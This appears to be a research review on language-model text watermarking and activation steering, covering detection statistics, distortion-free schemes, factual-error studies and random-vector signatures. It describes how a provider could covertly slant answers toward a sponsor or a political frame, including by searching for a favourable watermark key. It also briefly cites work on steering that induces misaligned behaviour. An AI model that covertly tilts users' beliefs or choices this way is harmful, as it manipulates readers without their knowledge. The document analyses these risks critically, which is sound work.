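# Text watermarking and model steering: can purpose, disclosure, access limits or technical checks separate legitimate use from covert influence?

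## What text watermarking and model steering do, and why their uses are hard to tell apart

Text watermarking and model steering are two ways of changing what a language model writes after its training has ended. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers cannot see but the holder of a secret key can test for. Steering pushes the output toward a chosen property, such as a formal tone or a favourable view of some product, while the model runs. A provider, meaning a company that runs a chat assistant for the public, can do either or both for ordinary reasons. Watermarks can help teachers and editors check whether a machine wrote a text, and steering can help keep an assistant from insulting its users. But similar operations could help someone trace the author of an anonymous letter or tilt an answer toward a sponsor, and the reader would normally notice nothing in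 either case.

### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its weights, a very large set of internal numbers, until it predicts well what comes next in a huge body of writing. The weights then stay fixed, and the model produces its answers one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word.

*How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic's account of its own watermark, uses the example of a model continuing the sentence "The weather today was cold and…". The model passes these words through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called activations. Loosely speaking, the activations represent that the topic is weather, that the tone is neutral and that an adjective would fit. The model uses the final layer's activations to compute a logit, or raw score, for every token it could write next.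 "Overcast" and "grey" score high, and "sugary" scores very low. A fixed rule converts the scores into probabilities, and a random draw weighted by those probabilities picks one token. The program adds that token to the sentence and repeats the process.

Because the model chooses each word by a random draw, the same request produces different wording on different occasions. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, an explainer with made-up odds (Anthropic has not published the real ones), gives "overcast" a 55 per cent chance. A program that always took the most likely word would write "overcast" every time. With a random draw, a reader who sees "grey" in one answer cannot tell whether it came up by luck or because somebody had changed the odds.

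### Where a provider can step in

The earliest chance to influence a model's output comes before the model has computed anything. Providers usually place a text called the system prompt ahead of the user's words, and users do not normally see it. If it contains an instruction to sound cheerful, the model computes different activations and therefore different odds for the next word, so "crisp" may become more likely than "grey". An instruction works in the same way whether it is hidden or open. In an illustration from Every, a request for an enthusiastic tone raises the chance of the word "huge" from 15 to 70 per cent.

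A provider can also alter the activations partway through the computation instead of changing the words directly. In activation steering, researchers look for a direction in those lists of numbers that is associated with some property of the text, then add it as a "steering vector" while the model is writing. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) used directions for formality, sentiment and complexity. A vector for positive sentiment would make the weather sentence more likely to end in "refreshing", even though the model has no instruction to sound positive.

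One stage later, the provider can slightly raise or lower the logits, the scores of individual tokens, before they are converted into probabilities. This need not rule out any token. A small bonus for "grey" makes "overcast" somewhat rarer but still possible. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) contrasts this with banning certain words, which makes them impossible and so leaves a gap that a patient tester might find.

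Ordinary software uses an arbitrary random number to draw each word. A provider can instead compute that number from a secret value, called the key, and the last few words of the text. The choices still look random, and over a long text "grey" turns up about as often as it would have otherwise, but someone with the key can check whether the words follow the pattern that the key would produce.

Such a rule is a runtime policy, meaning that the provider applies it between the trained model and the text the user receives. A system prompt is text that users sometimes extract or somebody leaks, but Camargo points out that changes to activations or logits put no words into the conversation for anyone to extract.

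### What the two techniques are for

The usual argument for watermarks is that machine text has become hard to recognise. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) lists schools, software development and web publishing as places where people need to know which text came from a model. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) adds concerns about misinformation and phishing. Major assistants now watermark their text, including Google's Gemini and the Claude models listed in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

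Anthropic explains the idea with a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at an arbitrary place, instead of rolling a die. The game goes on as before because the digits are effectively random. But anyone who later gets the list of moves and knows pi can work out that the players probably used it. In a watermark, the key plays the role of pi, and the detector is a program that uses the key to estimate how likely it is that a passage carries the mark. The detector needs a fair amount of text, because any single word could match by chance, and it needs places where more than one word would fit. Only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so that word provides no evidence either way.

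Google DeepMind describes its SynthID watermark as adjusting the probability scores of tokens, while Anthropic, which uses a version of the same method, writes that only the source of the randomness changes. These descriptions are consistent because they refer to different probabilities. For a particular key and a particular run of preceding words, the watermark does change the probabilities, and "grey" may become more likely. Averaged over all the keys the provider might have used, these changes cancel out, and "grey" keeps exactly the probability the model gave it. A watermark with this property is called distortion-free. Not all watermarks have it, and Dathathri and colleagues also describe a setting of their system that gives up some text quality to make detection easier.

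Steering has more everyday uses than watermarking. Developers steer models to make them more truthful, less toxic or better suited to a particular user. Camargo reviews methods that include Inference-Time Intervention, which changes a model's activations to get truthful answers, and DExperts. DExperts combines the model's next-word probabilities with those of an "expert" model that writes in the wanted manner and an "anti-expert" that writes in the unwanted one. A bank might steer its assistant toward formal language, or a tutoring service might steer its own toward short words, and few customers would notice or object.

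Watermarking and steering both make a model favor some words over others, but they differ, roughly, in where the preference comes from. A watermark's preferences come from a key and have nothing to do with meaning, so it may favor "grey" after one run of words and "overcast" after another. Steering has to favor the same kind of choice repeatedly, because otherwise the text would not drift toward the chosen property. Someone who can read the runtime policy can tell the two apart, but to someone who has only the finished paragraph, both look like a model picking among reasonable words.

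### The same tools in worse hands

An employee might use an AI assistant to polish an anonymous complaint about her employer. If the text carries an ordinary watermark and the employer can get it tested, he learns that the writer probably used that assistant, which in a small office may leave only a few possible authors. The 2026 paper *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* addresses this problem by proposing a signal that is too weak to reliably identify any one text as model-written, but strong enough to estimate how much of a large collection came from a model.

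A watermark can also carry information beyond the fact that it is present. A multi-bit watermark, such as the one in *StealthInk* (2025), encodes a short message in its pattern. If a provider used an account number as the message, anyone with the key could trace the complaint to the customer who generated it. Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. Readers have to trust such assurances because they can't see either kind of watermark in the text.

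The clearest harmful use of steering is commercial. Camargo uses the term "Probability Placement" for an undisclosed policy that makes a sponsor's product more likely to appear in what looks like an assistant's own advice. The assistant might name that product first more often, pair it with words like "reliable", or mention a rival's drawbacks but omit the same drawbacks in the sponsor's product. Every sentence can be true, and the answer contains no separate advertisement to label.

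A political version works the same way. When asked about a proposed regulation, an assistant can emphasize consumer protection and accountability, or compliance costs and paperwork. Either account is defensible, but consistently favoring one over a great many conversations would amount to an unannounced editorial line. Camargo says he is describing what the technology permits and has no evidence that major providers are doing this.

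### Hidden influence and open persuasion

From here on, covert influence means a systematic push on readers' beliefs or choices that they aren't told about and can't readily notice. The idea draws most on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019). *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines manipulation as hidden influence, and more fully as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if its targets are unaware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it even if they tried to work out what was affecting them.

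Persuasion differs from manipulation because it is open. Someone who persuades offers reasons, which the listener can weigh and reject. Coercion is usually wrong, but it is also open, because the person left with no acceptable alternative knows who removed the others. Manipulation need not involve lying. Susser and colleagues count lies as one method among several. Another is framing, which means presenting facts in a way that invites one interpretation. The regulation example above is very close to framing.

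The account makes some uses of language models easy to classify. A watermark is hidden, but a provider who uses it for its ordinary purpose of identifying text is not trying to change what the reader decides. The sponsor's policy is also hidden, and it exists to change a decision. Tone is harder to classify. A provider may make its assistant warmer because people enjoy warmth, and the same warmth may make them readier to follow its advice. Susser and colleagues allow for such mixed cases. They regard a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level as plausibly manipulative, but add that a greater benefit might still justify it.

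Klenk and Hancock (2019) challenge this account in *Autonomy and online manipulation*. They accept that online technologies influence people but deny that manipulation always takes away a person's autonomy. They imagine an app that helps its users reflect on their goals and free themselves from convention. One user drops several old friends to train for a triathlon, and on reflection she fully endorses the change. They argue that she seems both autonomous and manipulated. If they are right, finding a hidden influence isn't enough to show a loss of autonomy, and someone has to measure its effects on people. In a footnote they also question whether manipulation must be covert. This matters for any remedy that relies on telling people, because an influence might keep working, and remain objectionable, after its targets learn of it. The narrower term "covert influence" avoids this dispute because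 it means only that an influence is hidden and systematic, and leaves open how much harm it does.

### What outsiders can see

Most people who want to find out whether a provider is steering its assistant have black-box access, which means they can see only the system's inputs and outputs. White-box access lets someone inspect or change the model's weights and activations. Some services offer intermediate access, for example by reporting token probabilities along with the text.

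The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. This gives the public white-box access to the model, but not to other people's services built on it, whose operators may have added a system prompt, a steering vector or a change to the logits. Anyone who runs the model themselves can also steer it as they please or leave out the watermark.

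Attestation is one proposed way to help check whether a running service matches a published model. Hardware or software produces a signed statement of exactly which model and code ran, and others can verify it.

The question, then, is how anyone could separate the legitimate uses of these techniques from covert influence, given that the text alone seldom settles the matter. There are four main answers:

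- Purpose: a use is legitimate if the provider's aim is legitimate, as with identifying machine text or reducing abuse, and illegitimate if the aim is to move readers without their knowledge.
- Disclosure: a provider may mark or steer text provided that it tells the people affected what it is doing.
- Restricted access: safety depends on limiting who may hold the keys, run the detectors and set the steering controls.
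- Technical checks: outsiders should be able to establish what a provider does by testing its outputs, inspecting its models or verifying an attestation.

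## How both techniques change word choice, and where they differ

Camargo writes watermarking and steering as the same operation on the logits, the raw scores from which a model's word probabilities come. For every token the model could write next, the provider computes

new logit = old logit + λ × score

The score is set for each token by a rule outside the model, and λ (lambda) sets how much that rule counts. At λ = 0, the rule has no effect. Adding to a token's logit multiplies its odds. A bonus of 1 multiplies them by e, about 2.7. A bonus of 2 multiplies them by e², about 7.4, which turns an even choice between two words into odds of about 7.4 to 1.

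A watermark and a steering policy score candidate tokens in different ways. According to Raschka, who writes explainers on machine learning, a watermark uses a key and the last few tokens to produce a seed, uses the seed to score each candidate token, and makes the model more likely to choose tokens with good scores. The scores are pseudorandom, meaning a fixed calculation produces them but they look random to anyone without the key. Steering bases its scores on a target. For example, a classifier might estimate how favourable each possible continuation would sound, or a list might reward words that suit a brand.

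Steering can also use information about the individual user, which an ordinary watermark doesn't need because it treats all users alike. In Camargo's general form, both the score and λ may depend on the user. He describes a hypothetical provider that sets λ low for people it expects to resist a political frame and high for those it expects to accept it.

Camargo proves that a provider who can choose the scores freely can turn the model's probabilities into any others over the same tokens, which also limits what outputs can reveal about their causes. The provider sets λ to 1 and gives each token a score equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its wanted probability to its original one. For example, scores of −0.59 for the first word and +1.61 for the second turn a 90/10 choice into an even one. A token with zero original probability stays at zero whatever its score. Software that can add watermark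 scores to the logits can therefore add any other scores too, so the effect depends on the rule that supplies them.

### The green list

The scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023 is older than the ones now used in the large assistants, but it follows the formula most directly and researchers still use it as a baseline. Before each token, a program feeds the key and the preceding text into a hash function, which turns them into a number nobody could guess. The program uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, here of equal size, and gives a bonus only to the green tokens. The model then draws its next token in the usual way.

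The detector works without the model or the user's request. It uses the key to rebuild each list and counts how many tokens in the text are green. About half the tokens in unmarked text will be green by chance, so 200 tokens should include about 100 green ones. The standard deviation, or typical spread around that number, is the square root of 200 × ½ × ½, which is 7.07. If the detector finds 130 green tokens, that is 30 more than expected, and dividing 30 by 7.07 gives a z-score of 4.24. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

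For a given share of green tokens, the z-score grows with the square root of the text's length. With the same 65 per cent share, 100 tokens give a z-score of 3.0 and 800 give 8.5. The one-in-90,000 figure is the chance that unmarked text would look marked. The chance that a particular flagged essay came from a person also depends on how many unmarked essays the detector has examined.

Some detectors estimate that chance by running trials instead of using a formula. The detector on the page for Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) runs a permutation test, which compares how well the text fits the real key with how well it fits random keys. An operator who flags every text with an estimated chance below 1 per cent will wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts. The browser version tries only 100 random keys, so its estimate is coarse.

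### Two words and one bonus

Suppose an assistant is describing a laptop, and the model gives "reliable" and "adequate" a 50 per cent chance each. A sponsor's policy adds 2 to the logit for "reliable" every time. This raises the word's chance to 88 per cent, so it appears in about 880 of every thousand such answers.

A green list could add the same bonus, with each word independently green half the time. A quarter of the time, only "reliable" is green and its chance is 88 per cent. Another quarter of the time, only "adequate" is green and the chance of "reliable" drops to 12 per cent. In the remaining half, both words are green or both are red and nothing changes, so the average chance of "reliable" is 50 per cent. On any one occasion the green list may change the odds as much as the sponsor does, but it doesn't consistently favour either word.

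The gain and loss are unequal if the model starts at 90/10 in favour of "reliable". When only "reliable" is green, its chance rises to 98.5 per cent, a gain of 8.5 points. When only "adequate" is green, the chance of "reliable" falls to 55 per cent, a loss of 35 points. The loss is larger because a chance of 90 per cent has little room to rise. Averaged over the four cases, "reliable" drops to about 83 per cent and "adequate" rises from 10 to about 17 per cent, although nobody chose to favour it.

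A green list doesn't consistently favour any particular word, but it systematically helps unlikely words at the expense of likely ones. If the words are laptop brands, a small manufacturer that the model would otherwise recommend one time in ten is recommended one time in six. This bias is odd because it isn't designed to serve anyone's interests, and the provider may not know about it. It does more damage where the unlikely word is wrong. If "Mathematica" has a 99.9 per cent chance of following "Principia", and the key makes it red and the alternatives green, its chance falls to about 99.3 per cent, so the risk of an error at that word rises from one in a thousand to about seven in a thousand.

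### Watermarks that keep the average

Distortion-free watermarks avoid this flattening. Anthropic traces them to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. For each candidate token, the key and the recent text produce a number r between 0 and 1. The program raises r to the power 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and writes the token with the highest result.

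In the earlier 90/10 choice, if r is 0.5 for "reliable" and 0.9 for "adequate", "reliable" wins despite its lower r, because 0.5 to the power 1/0.9 is 0.46 and 0.9 to the power 10 is 0.35. If r were 0.95 for "adequate", its result would be 0.60 and it would win. Across all possible values of r, "reliable" wins exactly 90 per cent of the time.

The reason is that −ln(r)/p behaves like the random waiting time until a clock rings, where p is the clock's average rate of ringing. If two such clocks run side by side at rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the first one rings first nine times in ten. Choosing the earliest clock is the same as choosing the highest r to the power 1/p. It is also the same as adding a random number called a Gumbel variable to the logarithm of each token's probability and choosing the largest sum, which is why researchers call the method Gumbel-max. This closely resembles Camargo's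 formula, which adds a keyed score to the old logit. But the program takes the top token instead of making another random draw, because the score already contains all the randomness.

To detect the mark, a program recomputes r for each token in the text. Tokens chosen by the watermark tend to have an r close to 1. A common test sums −ln(1 − r) over the text. The total averages about 1 per token in unmarked writing and more in marked writing.

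SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Anthropic adapted, reaches the same goal with a knockout tournament. Dathathri and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. The program combines the key with the last four tokens to get a seed for the current position.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a row of zeros and ones, one digit for each round. Their standard setting has 30 rounds.
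3. The program draws candidates from the model's own probabilities. A likely token may enter many times.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. In round one, a candidate whose first digit is 1 beats a candidate whose first digit is 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners go on to round two, where the second digit decides, and so on.
5. The model writes the token that wins the final.

Thirty rounds would need more than a billion entrants, so the program calculates the odds of each result directly instead of running the matches. The detector looks up the digits of the tokens in a text. About half of the digits should be ones if the text is unmarked, and more than half if the tournament chose its tokens.

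A single round between two words shows why the average stays the same. If "reliable" and "adequate" start out equally likely, a quarter of the matches pair "reliable" with itself, a quarter pair "adequate" with itself, and half pair the two words with each other. If only "reliable" has a 1, it wins all the mixed matches and its chance rises to 75 per cent. If only "adequate" has a 1, the chance of "reliable" falls to 25 per cent. The table gives the chance of "reliable" under each method.

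| Which word the key favours | Green list, from 50% | Green list, from 90% | Tournament round, from 50% | Tournament round, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reliable" only | 88% | 98.5% | 75% | 99% |
| "adequate" only | 12% | 55% | 25% | 81% |
| both or neither | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| average | 50% | 83% | 50% | 90% |

In general, a word with probability p gains p(1 − p) when the key favours it and loses p(1 − p) when the key favours its rival. These changes cancel on average, whatever the value of p. They no longer cancel if more than two candidates enter each match, which is how Dathathri and colleagues trade text quality for easier detection. With three candidates per match, the word that started at 90 per cent would average 88 per cent.

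OpenAI chose a third design, textGrain, for ChatGPT. In a note dated 5 October 2026 on *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was extending its marking to text in the EU. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) explains the method. The program uses a key to sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random numbers, with a row for each block and several columns. It then uses the key to pick a column and raises the probability of blocks with high numbers in that column. The changes across all the columns must add up to zero, so the probabilities average out to the model's original ones.

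The new feature of textGrain is a limit on how much of each word choice the key may determine. Entropy measures how open a choice is. It is one bit for an even choice between two words and close to zero when one word is almost certain, as with "Mathematica". The key may determine only a set fraction of that entropy. If the fraction were one half, the key could shift an even choice to roughly 89/11 at most, and chance would decide the rest. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect than Gumbel-max once people have edited the text. They also construct a toy scheme with the same entropy limit that stays detectable where textGrain does not, so they attribute the loss to textGrain's small, fixed number of columns rather than to the leftover randomness.

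### What one fixed key does

A distortion-free watermark can still carry a slant, because it preserves the model's exact probability for each word only on average over all the keys the provider might have used, and a provider may use one key for months.

Under Gumbel-max, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee note, the keyed numbers completely determine the next token. Suppose an assistant has written "at that price I would buy a" and the model is evenly split between two brands. Without a watermark, half of the readers who get this sentence see each brand. With a fixed key, they all see the same brand, selected by luck, because the key and the preceding words are the same for everyone. The SynthID tournament comes close to this after 30 rounds, whereas textGrain would still show some readers the other brand.

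Dathathri and colleagues partly address the problem by turning the watermark off when the same few tokens recur within a response. Otherwise, the watermark would use the same random numbers each time a phrase recurred in a long answer. This protection applies only within a single response, so two people in separate conversations can still get the same result from the same key.

Over many differently worded answers, the key's random effects mostly cancel out. If 100 different phrasings lead up to the choice equally often, and the key determines the choice independently for each, the first brand's share will typically be within 5 points of 50 per cent. With 10,000 phrasings, it will typically be within half a point. A fixed key can therefore noticeably skew stock phrases, such as the first line of an answer to a very common question, but it hardly skews an assistant's output as a whole. The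 skews also have no common direction, so a key that favours one brand in laptops has no tendency to favour it in phones.

That reasoning holds only if nobody checked the keys' effects before choosing one. A provider with an interest in the outcome could generate many keys, test each on the questions it cares about, and keep the one that produces the most favorable answers for a sponsor. Every key it tested would be valid, and someone who read the code would find a genuine distortion-free watermark.

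Searching for a key can produce a strong slant across a few sentences, but only a negligible one across many. Assume again that the model is evenly split and that the key determines each phrasing independently. For 10 phrasings, about one key in a thousand favours the sponsor every time, and a computer could find one in moments. For 100 phrasings, about one key in 35 favours the sponsor at least 60 times, and the best of a million keys would do so about 73 times. For 10,000 phrasings, the best of a million keys would favour the sponsor only about 52.4 per cent of the time.

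The claim holds for a key chosen blindly and for slant across a broad range of text, but not when a provider hand-picks a key for a narrow target. A narrow target can still be valuable, since a few questions about which phone or bank to choose may come up millions of times a day. An ordinary steering score would slant the answers more strongly and with less trouble, so a provider would have reason to search for such a key mainly if it expected an inspection. Drawing the key from a public source of random numbers that the provider doesn't control would prevent this.

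### Whether readers get worse text

Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 set off a dispute over whether watermarking would make Claude write worse. In its explanation, Anthropic treats the choice between "overcast" and "grey" as one that hardly matters to the reader, and careful writers may object to that. Anthropic replies that the mark never makes Claude pick a word it wouldn't otherwise have considered, such as "nubilous". It also says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it has published no figures from them.

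In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson sides with the company. He argues that nearly every answer from a language model was already one sample from an enormous number of possible answers, all about equally good, so a watermark can affect which one is chosen without an ordinary user noticing. This seems right for a single answer under a distortion-free mark. An unmarked model would also have chosen between "overcast" and "grey" by chance, so a writer who objects to the word chosen is objecting to random choice in general. The argument doesn't apply to the green list, which selects less likely words more often than the unmarked model would.

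Comparing single answers cannot detect a loss of variety between answers. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee mention that Gumbel-max tends to give identical outputs for identical prompts, and that other researchers have designed variants to restore the diversity. Someone who dislikes a suggested opening line and asks the same question again in a new conversation would want a different line. Getting the same one would leave them worse off, even if it were as good as an unmarked line.

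In the largest trial, which looked at single answers, Google DeepMind served watermarked text to some Gemini users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. It found no statistically significant difference, and human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the mark, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because someone who asks a question usually can't tell that a date in the answer is off by a day.

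OpenAI tested accuracy more directly and saw little or no change in its benchmarks when it switched textGrain on, according to Search Engine Journal (2026). That makes serious harm to the model's abilities unlikely, but the model could still make more mistakes when copying names and figures into its prose.

### Watermarks and factual errors

*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how watermarking affects a model's ability to copy facts. The researchers gave a model a Wikipedia passage and asked it about facts in the passage: numbers, names and codes, dates, or descriptions. The model answered once without a watermark and once with one, under otherwise identical settings. They counted the answers that went from right to wrong, subtracted those that went from wrong to right, and called the result the net drop in factual accuracy. Each condition had 1,000 pairs of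 answers, 250 for each kind of fact. They tested three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B.

One example uses a passage about a patient's blood sugar. The unwatermarked answer correctly gives the night-time low as 78 mg/dL. The watermarked answer is fluent but gives it as about 73.

To compare the schemes fairly, they tuned each one until a detector caught 90 per cent of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unmarked ones. The table shows the net drop, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B at that setting, before and after their two proposed remedies.

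| Watermark | No remedy | Facts left unmarked | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET (green list that skips predictable words) | 15.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Green list | 12.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| GumbelSoft (Gumbel-max with more variety) | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| DiPmark (preserves average probabilities) | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel-max | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| SynthID-style tournament | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The figures for the other two models were similar. With the SynthID-style mark, the drop was 2.9 points on Mistral and 2.4 on Qwen. Stronger marks caused much larger drops. On Llama, when the mark was only strong enough for the detector to catch half of the marked texts, the drop was 2.1 points for the green list and 0.5 for the tournament. When it was strong enough for the detector to catch 98 per cent, the drops were 22.3 and 4.8.

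Ye and colleagues think the errors arise in two ways. The watermark can change the word that states the fact, as with "Mathematica" above. It can also change earlier, harmless words, after which the model relies less on the passage. To isolate the second effect, they watermarked the ordinary words of an answer but switched the watermark off whenever the next token was part of a fact. As the watermark on the earlier words got stronger, the model still gave less attention to the relevant part of the passage, meaning those tokens had less weight when it computed the next one. Attention fell further when the same question came last of three instead of first. In a related test with the green list, once an answer passed about 70 tokens, most of the errors were ones that remained even when the facts themselves were not watermarked.

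This fits the green list well, since its bonuses push the text toward less likely words. The results for the distortion-free schemes are harder to explain. A mark that leaves the probabilities unchanged on average should turn wrong answers right about as often as it turns right answers wrong, just as a second unmarked attempt would. For another such scheme, Unbiased Watermark, Ye and colleagues found that 7.1 per cent of answers went from right to wrong and 3.5 per cent went the other way. They gave the net drop of 3.6 points a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.1 to 3.9. That interval looks too narrow, because a thousand pairs with those counts would ordinarily leave an uncertainty of about two points either way, but even the wider interval excludes zero.

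Bad luck with a single key is a poor explanation for losses across several schemes and three models, though it might explain one such result. A more likely cause is that the tested versions were not fully distortion-free. Ye and colleagues adjusted the strength of every scheme to hit their detection targets, including Gumbel-max, which has no adjustable strength in its original form. They also used settings that penalise repeated words, which can interact with the watermark. The same doubt applies to their explanation based on attention. With a truly distortion-free watermark, the earlier words are, on average over keys, the kind the model would have written anyway, so they should not distract it from the passage.

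The 90 per cent detection target also matters because short answers full of names and numbers leave few free word choices, so a mark has to be very strong for a detector to find it. Under the green list at that setting, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 1.45 to 12.98. One severely damaged answer begins "Fasting glucrose range", and no company would release an assistant that wrote like that. Anthropic instead accepts a sparser mark in factual passages. The 0.5-point figure for a tournament at 50 per cent detection is probably a better guide to the assistants people use than the 2.7-point figure, but nobody has published a test of this kind on those assistants.

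The simpler of the two remedies removes the watermark's effect from any token that appears as a name, date or number in the source passage. It barely slows the model and cut the green list's drop from 12.9 points to 2.4, while strengthening the watermark on other words kept detection at 90 per cent. It needs a source passage in which software can find the facts, so it would not help when someone asks a question without supplying a passage and the model answers from its training.

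The second remedy increases the model's attention to the facts in the passage as it writes, by an amount matched to the loss the watermark causes. Together, the two remedies cut the errors by about 90 per cent at that detection rate. The attention boost is itself a form of steering, used here to improve accuracy. If a provider used it, customers would see the correct blood sugar reading, but not the watermark or the correction that offsets its damage.

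## Steering a model's internal activations to mark its text

The watermarks described so far take effect when a program scores or picks the next token. A provider can also mark text earlier in the computation by changing the model's activations. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026), a survey of watermarking methods, treats marks made inside the model as a separate group and notes that they may require access to its internals. Providers usually make these marks with activation steering, so the marks may also change the tone or content of the text.

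### Finding a direction and adding it

To make a steering vector for formal writing, a developer collects texts that are formal and texts that are informal but otherwise similar, and then:

1. runs the model over all the texts and records its activations at one layer;
2. averages the activations for the formal texts, does the same for the informal ones, and subtracts the second average from the first;
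3. multiplies the result by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at that layer for each token the model writes.

Suppose a model's activations had two numbers per token, instead of the thousands in a real model, and averaged (4, 1) for the formal texts and (1, 2) for the informal ones. Subtracting the informal average from the formal one gives the direction, (3, −1). If the activations are (2, 2) partway through a sentence, adding half the direction gives (3.5, 1.5), which is closer to the formal average. The later layers work from the changed numbers, so "regarding" might become more likely and "about" less likely.

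The same direction can measure how formal a text is. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results gives 11 for the formal average and 1 for the informal one, so a new text that scores 10 is probably formal. With an activation watermark, the provider steers the model along a direction while it writes, and later runs the finished text through an unsteered copy to see whether the score is unusually high.

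The strength is hard to set because too large an addition makes the output incoherent, and the right amount differs between models. Pletenev found that typical activations had a length of about 100 in one small model and 2,200 in another, so an addition that would make the first model's output incoherent would hardly affect the second's. He therefore set the strength as a fraction of each model's typical activation length.

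Adding a direction that detects a property doesn't always make a model's text show more of that property. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied directions in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that adding some of them reduced the property they detected. In Olmo 3 7B, for example, one direction gave high scores to short-sighted answers, but adding it made the model's answers less short-sighted. The researchers developed a way to identify such directions without generating text, and reversing those directions improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. So if a provider calls a vector "truthfulness" because it detects truthful text, adding that vector could still make answers less truthful.

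Steering can also affect behaviour unrelated to its target. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that vectors taken from the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original could cause harmful behaviour across unrelated tasks.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known public example of steering dates from May 2024. Anthropic researchers had been mapping the activations of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of "features". Only a small share of features is active at any one token (at most 5 per cent, according to *SAEMark* (2025)), and many correspond to something a person can name, such as the colour blue or a function definition in Python. One of Claude's features became active whenever the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture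 of it.

The researchers turned that feature up and let the public talk to the altered model for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the model suggested spending $10 on the bridge's toll and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic had not added a hidden instruction or retrained the model.

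This steering was plainly not covert, because users had to click a picture of the bridge to reach the model and the effect was comically strong. A provider could apply a similar operation more weakly, to a feature for a brand or a political party, without disclosing it.

### A random vector as a signature

A watermarking vector does not need to represent a concept, so Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) used random vectors in *LLM Self-Recognition*. They set 99.7 per cent of each vector's numbers to zero and drew the rest at random between −1 and 1. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so the vector changes only about 12 of them. The researchers added the vector at a middle layer for every token.

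To read the mark, they ran the finished text through the same model without steering and fed the activations to a small classifier, which predicted for each token which steering vector had been used. The majority prediction was taken as the result for the whole text.

The main experiment used two copies of the same model, each steered with a different random vector, and gave both the same 1,000 prompts. One set of prompts came from ELI5, a collection of questions from Reddit. The other, Fresh News, consisted of the first six words of recent *Guardian* articles, which the models had to continue for up to 512 tokens. The table gives the F1 score for whole texts. F1 combines the share of the classifier's attributions that are right with the share of each copy's texts that it correctly identifies. Perfect classification scores 100, and guessing between two equally common sources scores about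 50. The last column gives results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, without and with a steering vector.

| Model | F1, ELI5 | F1, Fresh News | MMLU, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 100 | 100 | 74.2% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1 | 99.1 | 65.9% → 65.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.5 | 88.3 | 58.5% → 57.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.3 | 83.8 | 44.2% → 43.3% |

The 8B models did clearly better than the smaller ones. Ministral had perfect detection scores, but it lost the most on MMLU, and steering more than doubled the perplexity of its ELI5 answers. Some of its detectability may come from steering that disturbed the model more. But Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.1 and lost less than one point on MMLU, so a strong signal doesn't require large damage.

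These scores measure how well the classifier could tell two marked copies apart. Ardoin and colleagues acknowledge that telling marked text from the model's ordinary output is harder, because only one of the two sources carries an added signal. They used this harder comparison to study the vectors, and found that mostly-zero vectors balanced text quality and detectability better than vectors that change every activation.

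A simpler detector, which measures only how closely a text's activations line up with each candidate vector, picked the right vector for 84.6 per cent of texts. This suggests that the words retain some information about the original direction. After DIPPER, a strong paraphrasing program that rewrites several sentences at a time, reworded the texts, the simple detector's accuracy fell to 77.8 per cent and the trained classifier's fell from 99.1 to 89.3 per cent.

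The reading model also has to be closely related to the writing model. A classifier trained on one version of Llama 3.1 8B, either base or instruction-tuned, scored 80 to 94 on texts by the other version. It scored 51 to 65 on texts by Ministral, which is at or not far above chance. Ardoin and colleagues compare this to subliminal learning, in which one model picks up hidden traits from another's text only if the models are closely related.

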